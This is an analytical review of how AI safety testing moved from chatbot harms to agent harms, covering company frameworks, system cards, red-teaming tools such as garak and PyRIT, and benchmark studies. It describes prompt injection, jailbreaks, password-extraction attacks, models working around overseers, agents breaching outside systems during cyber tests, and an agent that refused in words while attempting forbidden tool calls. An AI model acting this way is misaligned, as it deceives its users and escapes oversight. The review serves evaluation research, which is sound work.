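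No version of the three lists has a category for prompt injection, a deleted database or a payment to the wrong account. The frameworks were meant for much larger harms. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The frameworks therefore gave companies a strong reason to test for rogue replication and automated research, but no reason to test whether an agent could safely read its user's email.

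### When a written policy lags behind its own tests

Writing a test into a policy can also make the test harder to replace. Anthropic's first framework specified placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy. In 2024 its testers replaced them with tasks they thought better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. On one reading, the policy required a formal amendment first, so Anthropic (2026) lists the change in its policy change log among the cases in which it had not met the full letter of its rules.

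Hannan and Freeman's theory predicts that accountability causes this kind of friction, but here it was slight. The testers went ahead, and the next version of the policy removed the ambiguity. By July 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect, the company had issued nine versions in less than three years.

Early in 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. But it wrote that crossing the threshold was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, in February, it published a complete rewrite of the policy, built around regular risk reports.

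Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes misalignment in high-stakes settings as its first autonomy threat model and makes eight numbered claims about how much harm such misalignment could do. Some of the evidence comes from monitoring models used inside the company. A benchmark score is one piece of evidence among many in a report like this, so an outdated test can do less damage than it could when a score decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. However, GovAI points out that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to say about itself.

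The other two companies changed less. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision merged misalignment with machine learning research and added a new set of capability levels. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. OpenAI (2026) added a second framework in May to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

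### GPT-4's system card beside one from 2026

System cards give a better picture of everyday testing than frameworks do, because in them a company reports the tests it ran. In September 2026 Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a single model, one sold with stricter safeguards than the other. Its table of contents shows how much testing has changed since GPT-4.

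| Danger | GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | Prompts about hate speech, self-harm and crime; *RealToxicityPrompts* | Single requests and longer conversations; child safety; suicide and eating disorders |
| False statements | Hallucination tests | Hallucination tests; honesty under pressure |
| Bias | Probing by experts | Political even-handedness; a set of bias questions; election integrity |
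| Weapons | Experts compare the model with search engines | Human-run and automated tests for two levels of danger |
| Cyberattacks | Experts ask the model to find and exploit flaws | Four sets of hands-on tasks, one based on the Firefox browser |
| Autonomy | ARC's replication exercise | Measures of how far the model speeds up AI research; outside tests by METR |
| A user gives an agent a harmful job | One chemistry exercise | Malicious coding, computer use and influence campaigns |
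| Prompt injection | No reported test | Tests of coding, computer use and browsing |
| A model works around its overseers | Part of ARC's exercise | Simulated scenarios, covert side tasks and monitoring of real use inside the company |

The clearest addition is the chapter on agentic safety. Three and a half years earlier, GPT-4's risk areas did not include prompt injection. Anthropic now tests it separately for coding, computer-use and browsing agents, and also brings in outside red teams.

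Most of the older concerns remain, often under the same names. Anthropic still gives its models single harmful requests and counts bad replies, much as OpenAI did in 2023. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a slightly lower share of harmless replies to single requests than for Claude Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. Testers have extended the method to conversations of several turns, on subjects such as biological weapons and surveillance.

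Some subjects have lost their place. The 2026 card has no heading for privacy, economic effects or users' overreliance on the model, and none for *RealToxicityPrompts*. ARC's replication exercise has gone from the headings as well. "Acceleration" is still there, but with a new meaning. In 2023 OpenAI asked forecasters whether releasing GPT-4 would make rival companies race harder, and the forecasters expected that waiting another six months would help. In 2026 Anthropic measures whether the model makes its own research go faster. (A missing heading is weak evidence that testing has stopped, since a company can fold an old test into a broader one. Privacy, for instance, partly survives in the conversations about surveillance.)

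The Mythos 5.1 card has about 125 pages on safety testing. The chapter on harmful requests, mental health and bias takes up 18 of them, and the chapter on agentic safety takes up 13. The alignment assessment, much of which concerns how the model behaves on long tasks, takes up 49. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but a team that had stayed with chatbot tests is unlikely to have produced this document.

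Part of the contrast may reflect differences between OpenAI and Anthropic rather than changes from 2023 to 2026. But OpenAI's own cards changed in the same direction. Its card for GPT-5.2 includes results from prompt injection benchmarks, according to a VentureBeat comparison.

Outside testers have also changed what they look for. METR's staff once asked whether GPT-4 could copy itself, and METR now asks whether a model dramatically speeds up research at the company that made it. For its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR did not try to judge whether the model was aligned, and it did not test for everyday agent harms, such as a misdirected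 payment. The public depends on Anthropic's own results and on other outsiders for evidence about those harms.

The new tests are already becoming outdated. In one, the model has to plan and run a covert influence campaign against simulated people. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. But the company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (scores are too high to distinguish between models) and because a model that can fool simulated people may not be able to fool real ones.

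Testers have kept adding to their set of tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the tests for that model included longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Two months earlier, the company had disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had broken into outside organizations' systems during cyber tests.

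### How late, and who was early

Whether testing came before the danger depends on the agent risk. For autonomous replication, it did. ARC tested for it in a model that turned out to be incapable of it, and OpenAI tested again a year later and got the same result. The field was therefore slowed by something other than a failure to imagine that a language model might act on its own.

For everyday agent harms, published test results did lag well behind the discovery of the problem. Security researchers were discussing prompt injection by September 2022. In March 2023 OpenAI launched plugins, which let ChatGPT read web pages and use outside services, and said at the time that its red teamers had found ways for unprotected plugins to carry out prompt injections and send fraudulent emails. Measured results first appeared in system cards nearly two years later, in OpenAI's card for Operator in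 January 2025 and Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February. OpenAI may well have run private tests in the meantime, in which case the delay in testing was shorter than the delay in publication.

Agent tests then quickly became routine. Anthropic gave agentic safety its own chapter in the Claude 4 card in May 2025 and listed it among the standard areas for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. A year later, the chapter was so settled that *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the newest card, could follow the same chapter numbers as in September and focus on what was new.

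A plausible reason for the two-year gap is that neither the moderation teams nor the autonomy researchers were responsible for everyday harms caused by agents. Moderation had the staff and the software, but its tests covered only a model's replies. Autonomy research had begun in 2016 with broken vases and stuck boxes, ordinary accidents of the kind an agent with access to email can cause. By 2023 it had shifted its focus to catastrophe, and the frameworks then made that focus policy. If so, the companies' threat model for moderation was out of date, while their threat model for autonomy was ahead of events.

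Outsiders took several of the first steps. ARC ran the replication test, and university researchers and the UK AI Security Institute helped produce the agent benchmarks of 2024, before the companies' cards had chapters on the subject. Some funders were also asking for such benchmarks by then. The outsiders' early role is only weak evidence for the prediction that newcomers move first, because ARC's team existed to study dangerous autonomy.

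Anthropic's record fits the anchoring explanation less well. By 2022 it had collected nearly 39,000 attacks on chatbots, about as large a commitment to the old methods as any company had made. A year later it published the first framework, which covered autonomy. VentureBeat compared the three companies' disclosures on prompt injection and found that only Anthropic published attack success rates for each setting in which its agent worked. OpenAI gave benchmark scores without that breakdown, and Google reported only that its model had improved on earlier ones.

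Anthropic was not among the last to adopt newer kinds of safety tests, which suggests that experience with chatbot tests was not the main cause of delay. But Anthropic may have avoided the delay because different people worked on the two kinds of tests, or because some of its founders had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Three companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and a company that publishes more does not necessarily test more.

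## How benchmarks and test software fix what counts as a danger

It's unclear from the companies' own reports whether old benchmarks and test software held safety teams back. But most of these tools are public, so anyone can check what goes into them, what they store, and which harms would never appear in the results.

### How a worry becomes a standard test

*RealToxicityPrompts*, a 2020 set of sentence openings, turned a broad worry about abusive language into a test researchers could run. Anyone who used it was in effect defining toxicity as a high score from Perspective, a moderation program, on a single completed sentence. The test contained no long conversations, so it could not measure abuse that builds up over one.

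Reusing the set took little work and let OpenAI compare GPT-4's toxicity rate with GPT-3.5's on the same test. The rate was informative mainly because of that comparison, which a better test would not have allowed.

The set then went into garak, the security scanner that gave the split payment a score of 0. Anyone who installs garak gets a test made from the sentence openings most likely to draw out toxic text. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) also say in *garak* that the scanner relies on content moderation research to spot bad output. A method for moderating online comments thus ended up in a benchmark, a company's report and a general security tool.

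A tester who worries about split payments gets much less help. They need a simulated account with a spending limit, an agent with permission to pay, a way to store the whole series of payments, and a rule that adds them up. None of this is very difficult, but it takes longer than adding another hundred jailbreaks to a list, and there is no result from last year to compare with the new one. With a release two weeks away, a team may well add the jailbreaks, even though nobody has decided that payments don't matter.

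This kind of lock-in has limits, because anyone can still test for a new harm when the format is old. The format just makes some tests less work than others, and how much less depends on the software.

### What the test software can record

garak has four main parts. A generator is the system under test, which can be anything that returns text when it receives text. A probe sends it prompts, sometimes thousands in a run. A buff changes the prompts, for instance by paraphrasing or encoding them, and a detector scores the replies. Each line of the resulting log holds a prompt, the replies to it and their scores. In this format there is a place for what the model wrote, but none for whether a file still exists or how much money is left in an account. (A tester could wrap an agent in a program that returns a written log of its actions, but would then have to write a suitable detector too.)

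Some detectors only look for fixed phrases. One searches the model's reply for strings such as "successfully jailbroken" to catch a family of jailbreaks called DAN, short for "do anything now". Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that such a detector finds one known problem and misses anything new, so they also use trained classifiers.

Garak does more than test for old threats, though. Derczynski and colleagues argue for exploration over benchmarking, partly because developers can learn to score well against known attacks without making their models any safer against others. One of garak's probes uses a second model to hold a conversation with the target and adapt its attack to the answers. Another tests whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist, since a criminal could register an invented name and publish malware under it. Its detector looks the package up in a real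 online repository, so it already checks something outside the model's reply. The tool has also grown. Its page on PyPI, the main site for Python software, is titled *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. The page now puts the number of probes at more than 190 and describes garak as suitable for whole applications, including the tools around a model.

Microsoft's red team developed PyRIT, another open-source tool, from one-off scripts. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader design than garak's. The tool handled long conversations as well as single prompts, and it could send an attack to places other than a model, such as an email or a web page that a model might later read. Testers could therefore already use it to set up a prompt injection in 2024. Its scoring was more conventional and assessed a model's responses.

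In one demonstration, PyRIT used an attacking model to talk a chatbot called Gandalf into revealing a password, and succeeded on the first four of ten levels. Scoring the reply works well here because the password is either in it or not. It would work less well for an injected email that makes an agent forward a document without telling its user and then write a polite summary.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) credits PyRIT with a major shift at Microsoft, from fully manual probing to red teaming with automated support. It also stresses that automation lets testers repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely a failure is. Automation can free people to look for more unusual problems, but it also makes the attacks it covers even easier to run, which widens the gap in effort between them and the attacks it leaves out.

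Inspect was used to test agents early on. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* dates the software to 2024, and Andriushchenko and colleagues ran their harmful agent tasks on it that year. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* page lists tool use and multi-turn conversations among the built-in components, and the institute's guide now also covers outside agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. Testing such agents requires precautions that chatbot tests don't need. The institute describes three kinds of isolation: limits on which tools the model can use, barriers to stop it escaping onto the host computer, and controls on its network access.

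Developers can also change what each record contains. The chip company NVIDIA, where garak's lead author worked, helped build that scanner with one prompt per record. A year later, NVIDIA and the security company Lakera tested a research assistant, an agent that gathers material and writes reports. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) released 10,796 log files from this work in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. Each file covers a whole run of the agent, including the tool calls between the first request and the final report.

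Of the three tools, only garak was built mainly around single exchanges, and it has since moved beyond them. By the end of 2024, teams had software for testing agents. Any delay the software caused was therefore probably short, and the tests people chose to run on it may matter more.

### What 210 safety benchmarks look for

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks on subjects from bias and privacy to jailbreaks. It sorts them by whether researchers are watching for the risk and whether they understand it.

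| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Watched for and understood | 170 | A fixed list of jailbreaks |
| Anticipated but poorly understood | 33 | A program that searches for new jailbreaks |
| Understood in other research but neglected in safety testing | 5 | A model meets data unlike anything in its training |
| Unforeseen | 2 | Agents in a group start copying one another |

The first row accounts for 81% of the total. The 170 show a strong preference for dangers that someone has already described, whatever kind of system they concern. They don't prove that safety testing is stuck on chatbots, because a known risk isn't the same as a chatbot risk. For example, a fixed set of emails with hidden instructions tests agents for a known risk, while a program that invents new ways to make a chatbot swear belongs in the second row.

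Two other counts are more relevant to chatbots. In 143 of the benchmarks (68%), a model gets one message and gives one answer, so they can't test for harms that take several steps. The data is fixed in 186 (89%), which makes scores easy to compare but leaves the test unchanged until someone rewrites it.

Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. These rates can be hard to interpret even when the system being tested is a chatbot. According to ICML's *How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a machine learning workshop talk, attack success rates often reflect a change in style, because newer models have moved away from judgemental refusals. If a teenager asks how to make a firework, an older model might only refuse, while a newer one might explain the danger and suggest a safe experiment. A judge that looks for refusals would record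 the newer model's answer as a successful attack.

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) include a statement of which risks they cover and which they leave out. Without one, someone deciding whether to release a model could take a good score on a "safety benchmark" as evidence about dangers it doesn't test. A test format could therefore narrow a team's idea of danger even if nobody on the team habitually thinks in terms of older threats.

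Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat their exact counts as indicative. They kept adding benchmarks only until new batches stopped showing new patterns, so their sample isn't exhaustive. They also give every benchmark equal weight, whether every large company runs it or nobody has used it since its publication.

### What companies publish and what the EU asks for

The benchmarks that companies report are one indication of which ones matter in practice. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. All five reported scores on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Safety tests were less common. OpenAI and Anthropic reported BBQ, which tests for social bias, and OpenAI and Microsoft reported TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions.

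Prandi and colleagues asked whether benchmarks like these would help a company follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it are presumed to meet the matching requirements of the EU's AI Act. The code names four risks that providers of the most powerful models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

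The researchers used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the abilities and tendencies that the code lists. They had first compared its judgements with those of human experts on 597 questions and found good agreement. No question dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. Loss of control as a whole accounted for 844 questions, or 0.4%. Of those, 813 were matched to misalignment, but most came from philosophy exams and tested whether the model knew ethical theories.

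Harmful manipulation, by contrast, appeared to account for 88% of the questions. The figure is high because Prandi and colleagues classed ordinary factual questions as tests of hallucination, and hallucination as a component of manipulation. Under this method, a geography exam can count as a test of manipulation, even though it provides very little evidence of whether a model could persuade someone to hand over their savings.

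Prandi and colleagues suggest that the pattern reflects history, since people worried about visible failures such as bias and misinformation long before models became highly autonomous. This is essentially the anchoring explanation, but their evidence isn't enough to support it. None of the six benchmarks is an agent test, and most measure general ability, so we wouldn't expect one like MMLU to include questions about escaping human control. OpenAI had already tested GPT-4o for self-replication the year before, with tasks built for the purpose. The study therefore gives a good reason not to rely on these six benchmarks as evidence under the code, but it shows little about what safety teams were testing.

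*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) covers more than the earlier work. Its tests include harmful requests in all four of the code's areas, and its dashboard shows where results are missing. But harmful requests are an awkward way to test for loss of control, because much of the worry is about what an AI system might do without being asked for anything harmful.

### How different are the agent benchmarks?

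Researchers were writing tests for agents while the older benchmarks stayed in use. Only two of the 40 agent benchmarks in the survey by Li and colleagues date from 2023, and the sharpest growth came in 2025. One of the earliest, MACHIAVELLI, consists of 134 text adventure games in which an agent can often win more points by behaving badly.

The danger comes from a user who asks for harm in only four of these 40 benchmarks. Most would still work this way if testers had mostly adapted old formats, as the anchoring explanation predicts.

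| Main source of the danger | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Material the agent reads or receives | 13 |
| Other agents | 9 |
| Pressure from the task, such as a sales target | 8 |
| The agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown | 6 |
| A user who asks for harm | 4 |

This is clear evidence against the prediction, at least for researchers who publish benchmarks. Safety teams inside companies may have adopted the new tests more slowly than academics wrote them.

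Some features of chatbot testing did carry over. Twelve of the 40 benchmarks use the attack success rate, or a close variant, as their main measure, although that is a natural choice for any test of attacks. More worryingly, 24 measure only safety and not whether the agent can still do useful work, so they can't distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses every task.

Most agent benchmarks also share a basic design. In 34 of them the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with imitation or restricted tools, and 26 give it only a fixed set of tools. In 28, fixed rules decide the score. A sandbox is sensible because it keeps the test agent from emailing real customers, and a rule that inspects an account balance is more reliable than another model's opinion. But the person who writes the rule has to know in advance which harm to check for. A rule that only checks whether money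 reached the attacker's account won't detect that the agent also sent the customer's password to a stranger.

Li and colleagues argue that artificial settings can make agents look safer than they are. In one benchmark with real tools in sealed-off computers, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the risky tasks, even though the instructions were harmless. In ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. These figures come from different tasks and models, so the gap may have other causes. Testers accept less realism because it saves time. Setting up a test in ToolEmu takes about 15 minutes, compared with eight hours in a real sandbox. However, human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found as real risks.

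The 40 benchmarks have gaps that no design choice explains. None is mainly designed to check whether an agent behaves just as safely when a user rewords the request, or whether one early mistake leads to worse ones later. None tests what happens when the software around the agent summarizes a long history and drops a safety instruction, although Li and colleagues cite real incidents of this. Researchers moved to testing agents fairly quickly, but mostly for dangers that fit into a short, self-contained task.

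### When a test stops measuring its danger

Agent benchmarks can also saturate quickly, with scores too high to tell models apart. InjecAgent, from 2024, tests how vulnerable agents are to prompt injection. GPT-4 followed the hidden instructions in 24% of the original cases, and in 47% with a stronger form of the attack. When Li and colleagues tried 50 of the stronger cases on 12 newer models, ten resisted every one. But every attack in a sample from *AgentDojo* succeeded against three of those ten. A team that used only InjecAgent might have concluded that prompt injection was no longer a problem.

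A benchmark can also have poor construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. Yu and colleagues describe safety scores as proxies for proxies, because researchers first reduce an idea such as fairness to a set of prompts, then reduce the answers to a number. Yu and colleagues also point out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users.

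*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of this problem, examined whether safety benchmarks measure safety or just how capable a model is. It uses "safetywashing" to mean passing off gains in general ability as gains in safety.

They began with a table of 26 chat models and their scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as maths problems and exam questions. Call the table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test would dominate just because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the set of weights, PC₁, that spreads the models out as much as possible along a single line. The capability score of model *i* is its weighted total:

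capability scoreᵢ = (B × PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table, so models that did well on one ability test tended to do well on the others.

The last step was to compare the ranking by capability with the ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. If no two models tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five models, ranked 1 to 5 for capability. If their safety ranks are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, so the safety test is mostly repeating the capability ranking. If their safety ranks are 4, 5, 2, 3 and 1, ρ is −0.8, and the more capable models tend to be less safe.

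About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The table shows some examples, with all scores arranged so that higher means safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.822 |
| Coping with questions written to fool earlier models | 0.815 |
| Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.812 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.314 |
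| Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous questions | −0.373 |
| Not just agreeing with the user | −0.668 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. By that standard, the benchmarks in the first three rows also measured general ability.

The jailbreak result is awkward for anyone who thinks that chatbot tests had become useless by 2024. More capable models weren't automatically better at resisting jailbreaks, so these tests measured something that developers still had to work on. (A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, of course. A test that gave out random scores would have one too.)

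The trick questions in the second row are a better example of a test that stayed in use after it stopped serving its purpose. Researchers wrote them to target the weaknesses of earlier language models, and Ren and colleagues think the questions may once have measured something distinct from ability. As models improved, the questions became just another measure of ability, but people still classified them as robustness tests.

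Benchmark developers can do little to stop others from misusing their work. BBQ tests for bias with ambiguous questions and includes clear ones for comparison. Scores on the clear questions correlate with capability at 0.768, and Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting those scores as a safety result anyway.

A serious objection to the method is that newer models tend to be more capable and have usually had more safety work put into them, so their capability and safety scores would rise together even if the benchmark measured safety perfectly. The result also depends on the choice of models, and a researcher could lower the correlation by including several that had received special safety training. It is therefore safer to read the numbers as describing those models in 2024 than as a fixed property of the benchmarks. Comparing only models with similar training would help.

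Ren and colleagues propose that the makers of new safety benchmarks publish the correlation with capability, look for measures that don't depend on it, and check again when training methods change. They illustrate this with calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance of rain. One common measure, the Brier score, combines two things. If *c* is the model's confidence and *a*(*c*) is how often it is right at that level of confidence, the score is the average of

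(a(c) − c)² + a(c)(1 − a(c))

and lower is better. Suppose one model is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is 0 for each. But the second term is 0.0475 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Ren and colleagues recommend using only the first term, in the form of its square root. Across the language models, this cut the correlation with accuracy from 0.955 to 0.201.

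### Proposals for better benchmarks

The easiest improvement would be for every benchmark to list what it leaves out, which is the first of ten recommendations from Yu and colleagues. A jailbreak benchmark, for instance, could state that it doesn't cover manipulation over several messages. If the list appeared beside the score in a release review, someone might at least ask who was testing the rest.

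Another proposal is to grade harms by severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks do this, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades. Among the 40 agent benchmarks, two weight their scores by severity. In the others, an agent that sends an unnecessary notification can count the same as one that sends $10,000 to the wrong account. Yu and colleagues recommend learning from established scales such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Ghosh and colleagues, however, say that this scale is no longer sufficient for agents, because a small flaw in one component can lead to serious harm once the whole system acts on it. Safety teams that borrow it could end up with another tool built for an earlier kind of threat.

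Yu and colleagues also suggest taking into account how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 95.1% of the hateful requests in one benchmark and 80.6% of the sexual ones. Neither figure looks alarming. But in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, hateful requests made up 0.14% of the total and sexual ones 5.93%. Multiplying the numbers gives about 7 hateful answers per 100,000 requests and 1,150 sexual ones. (The main text of the paper mixes up the figures for sexual and violent content, so these follow the appendix.)

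That is useful for a chatbot that has been in use for years. For agents, it could make anchoring worse, because the shares come from records of what people used to ask chatbots. A new kind of attack on agents has no history, so its share would be close to zero, and a team using the formula would ignore it. The team would need estimates of how common an attack could become, which are much harder to get.

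Li and colleagues propose that researchers report the threat model of every new agent benchmark, along with how much authority the agent has, how realistic the setting is, how much the results vary between runs, and several other details. They also want the field to settle on a shared set of eight to ten benchmarks covering all the main risks. This would make it much easier to compare models and follow their progress, but it would also recreate the conditions that kept *RealToxicityPrompts* in use. Everyone would report the same few numbers, and anyone who identified a new danger would have to win a place for it among them.

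Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of a benchmark and revising it as the world changes. They cite benchmarks that already draw on current news or repeat their human evaluations every two months. A shared benchmark could do both, with a fixed part for comparing models over time and a part that its organizers have to replace every year. The yearly part would cost more and produce less comparable scores, so companies would probably need outside pressure to keep running it.

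## Whether chatbot safety scores predict how agents behave

How much a safety team loses by relying on chatbot tests depends partly on how well chat scores predict agents' behavior. If models refused harmful requests as often when working as agents as they do in chat, the team would lose little. It would still miss prompt injection and unintentional errors, but it would know roughly how an agent responds to a user's harmful requests.

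Chatbot safety scores could predict how agents behave in two ways. A model's refusal rate might stay the same once the model has tools. Or every model's rate might fall by a similar amount. Chat tests would then overstate how often agents refuse, but a team could still use them to pick the safer of two models.

### The same requests with and without tools

In an early comparison from 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues took 76 of their 110 agent tasks and wrote a similar request for each that a chatbot could satisfy with a single answer. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests but 50.0% of the agent tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%, and two older Claude models also refused about seven percentage points less often as agents. The four models ranked in the same order on both tests, so anyone choosing by chat refusals would also have chosen the safest agent.

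With a jailbreak added, it would not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku each refused 72.7% of the chat requests under attack. As agents, Sonnet refused 29.5% and Haiku 90.9%. (Some of these differences may come from the wording, since the chat requests only resembled the agent tasks.)

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of the AgentHarm requests fixed and changed only the instructions and tools around them. They tested eight open-weight models. The table shows how often each model refused in plain chat, when the tools were listed but it was told to answer in prose, and when it was told to use the tools.

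| Model | Chat | Tools listed, answer in prose | Tools listed, act |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% |

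Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.1-8B look equally safe in chat, but with tools one refuses two-thirds of the requests and the other a tenth. Across all eight models, the Spearman correlation between safety rankings in chat and with tools is only about 0.24. The chat test is close to saturation, with seven of the eight scores between 89% and 100%, which partly explains the low correlation. Scores on the agent test still differ clearly between models.

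Much of the drop appears as soon as the tools are listed, before anyone asks the model to use them. A system prompt that encourages tool use has little effect when no tools are attached.

Rodríguez and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity to see whether tools keep them from detecting harmful requests. A pattern of activity that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat still separated them fairly well when tools were present, but the harm signal had to be stronger before the model refused. The training that links detecting harm to refusing seems to work less well with tools, although the experiments can't show which stage of training is responsible.

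One limit of the study is that its two measures aren't identical, since a program checked for tool calls while a language model judged the chat replies. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, and they tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters.

A refusal rate can also hide what happens to individual requests. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote chat and tool versions of 384 harmful requests and calculated, for each of five open models,

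divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call ÷ all requests refused in chat

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-14B each refused about 290 requests in chat. When given tools, Llama made unsafe calls for about 67 of the requests it had refused, and Qwen for about 150. Across the five models, the share of refusals that became unsafe calls ranged from 10% to 52%. The 10% figure makes that model look safer than it was, because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, which may have encouraged the models to use them.

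### Refusing in words while acting

An agent can also refuse a request in its text but try to carry it out through a tool call in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on jailbreak scenarios in six fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. They counted a gap whenever an agent attempted a forbidden tool call but its final message refused the request and disclosed no personal data. Because this compares two outputs of the same agent, it tests whether scoring the text is enough to judge an agent's safety, but not directly whether a chatbot score predicts an agent score.

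Even when the system prompt told agents to check that each action was authorized, the six models produced 219 such cases, in about 5% of the runs. When the prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 ended with a refusal in 266 runs, and in 211 of them (79%) it had attempted a forbidden call. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. In one log, Claude correctly identified a jailbreak and wrote that it should not help bypass security. It then tried to read four live passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. (They did, and blocked it.)

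Some of the 219 cases may be less alarming than they sound, because in four of the six fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. An agent that read a file and then declined to share its contents would still have failed.

Under a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute this mainly to Claude avoiding tools altogether, since it made no calls in 74% of runs. All six models did badly in runs with at least one call. But making no call is the right response to a harmful request, so excluding runs without calls also excludes many of Claude's successes. Distinguishing good judgement from general reluctance would require knowing how readily each model uses the same tools for legitimate work.

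The system prompt also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16% of runs with the prompt that encouraged tool use and in 73% with the cautious one. No chat score could predict a single agent score for such a model, because its agent score changes with the prompt. The whole experiment, with more than 17,000 runs, cost only about $120 in fees to the model providers.

### When the ranking survives

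Chat scores were much better predictors of agent behavior in an October 2026 study of models that accept images. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests with a picture attached, such as a photo of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. Each model answered once without tools and once with tools for zooming in, reading text, labelling objects and running code on the image.

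Every model refused less often with tools, by between 2.3 and 12.6 percentage points. But adding tools hardly changed the models' ranking. The published averages give a Spearman correlation of about 0.95, so anyone choosing between these models could have relied on the scores without tools.

Two differences may explain why this is so far from the 0.24 for the AgentHarm requests. First, the failure rates without tools ranged from 14% to 66%, which makes a stable ranking easier. Second, the tools here helped the model look at a picture, and the harm was still a written answer, whereas in AgentHarm the model uses tools to carry out the harm. Chat scores may therefore predict an agent's behaviour best when its work is mostly answering questions, though two studies aren't enough to establish that.

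Takehi and colleagues suspect that tool output buries the original request. When they repeated the request and picture just before the final answer, failures fell by 7.6% on average. The content of the tool output seemed to matter less, since a fake zoom tool that returned the picture unchanged led to almost the same failure rate as a real one.

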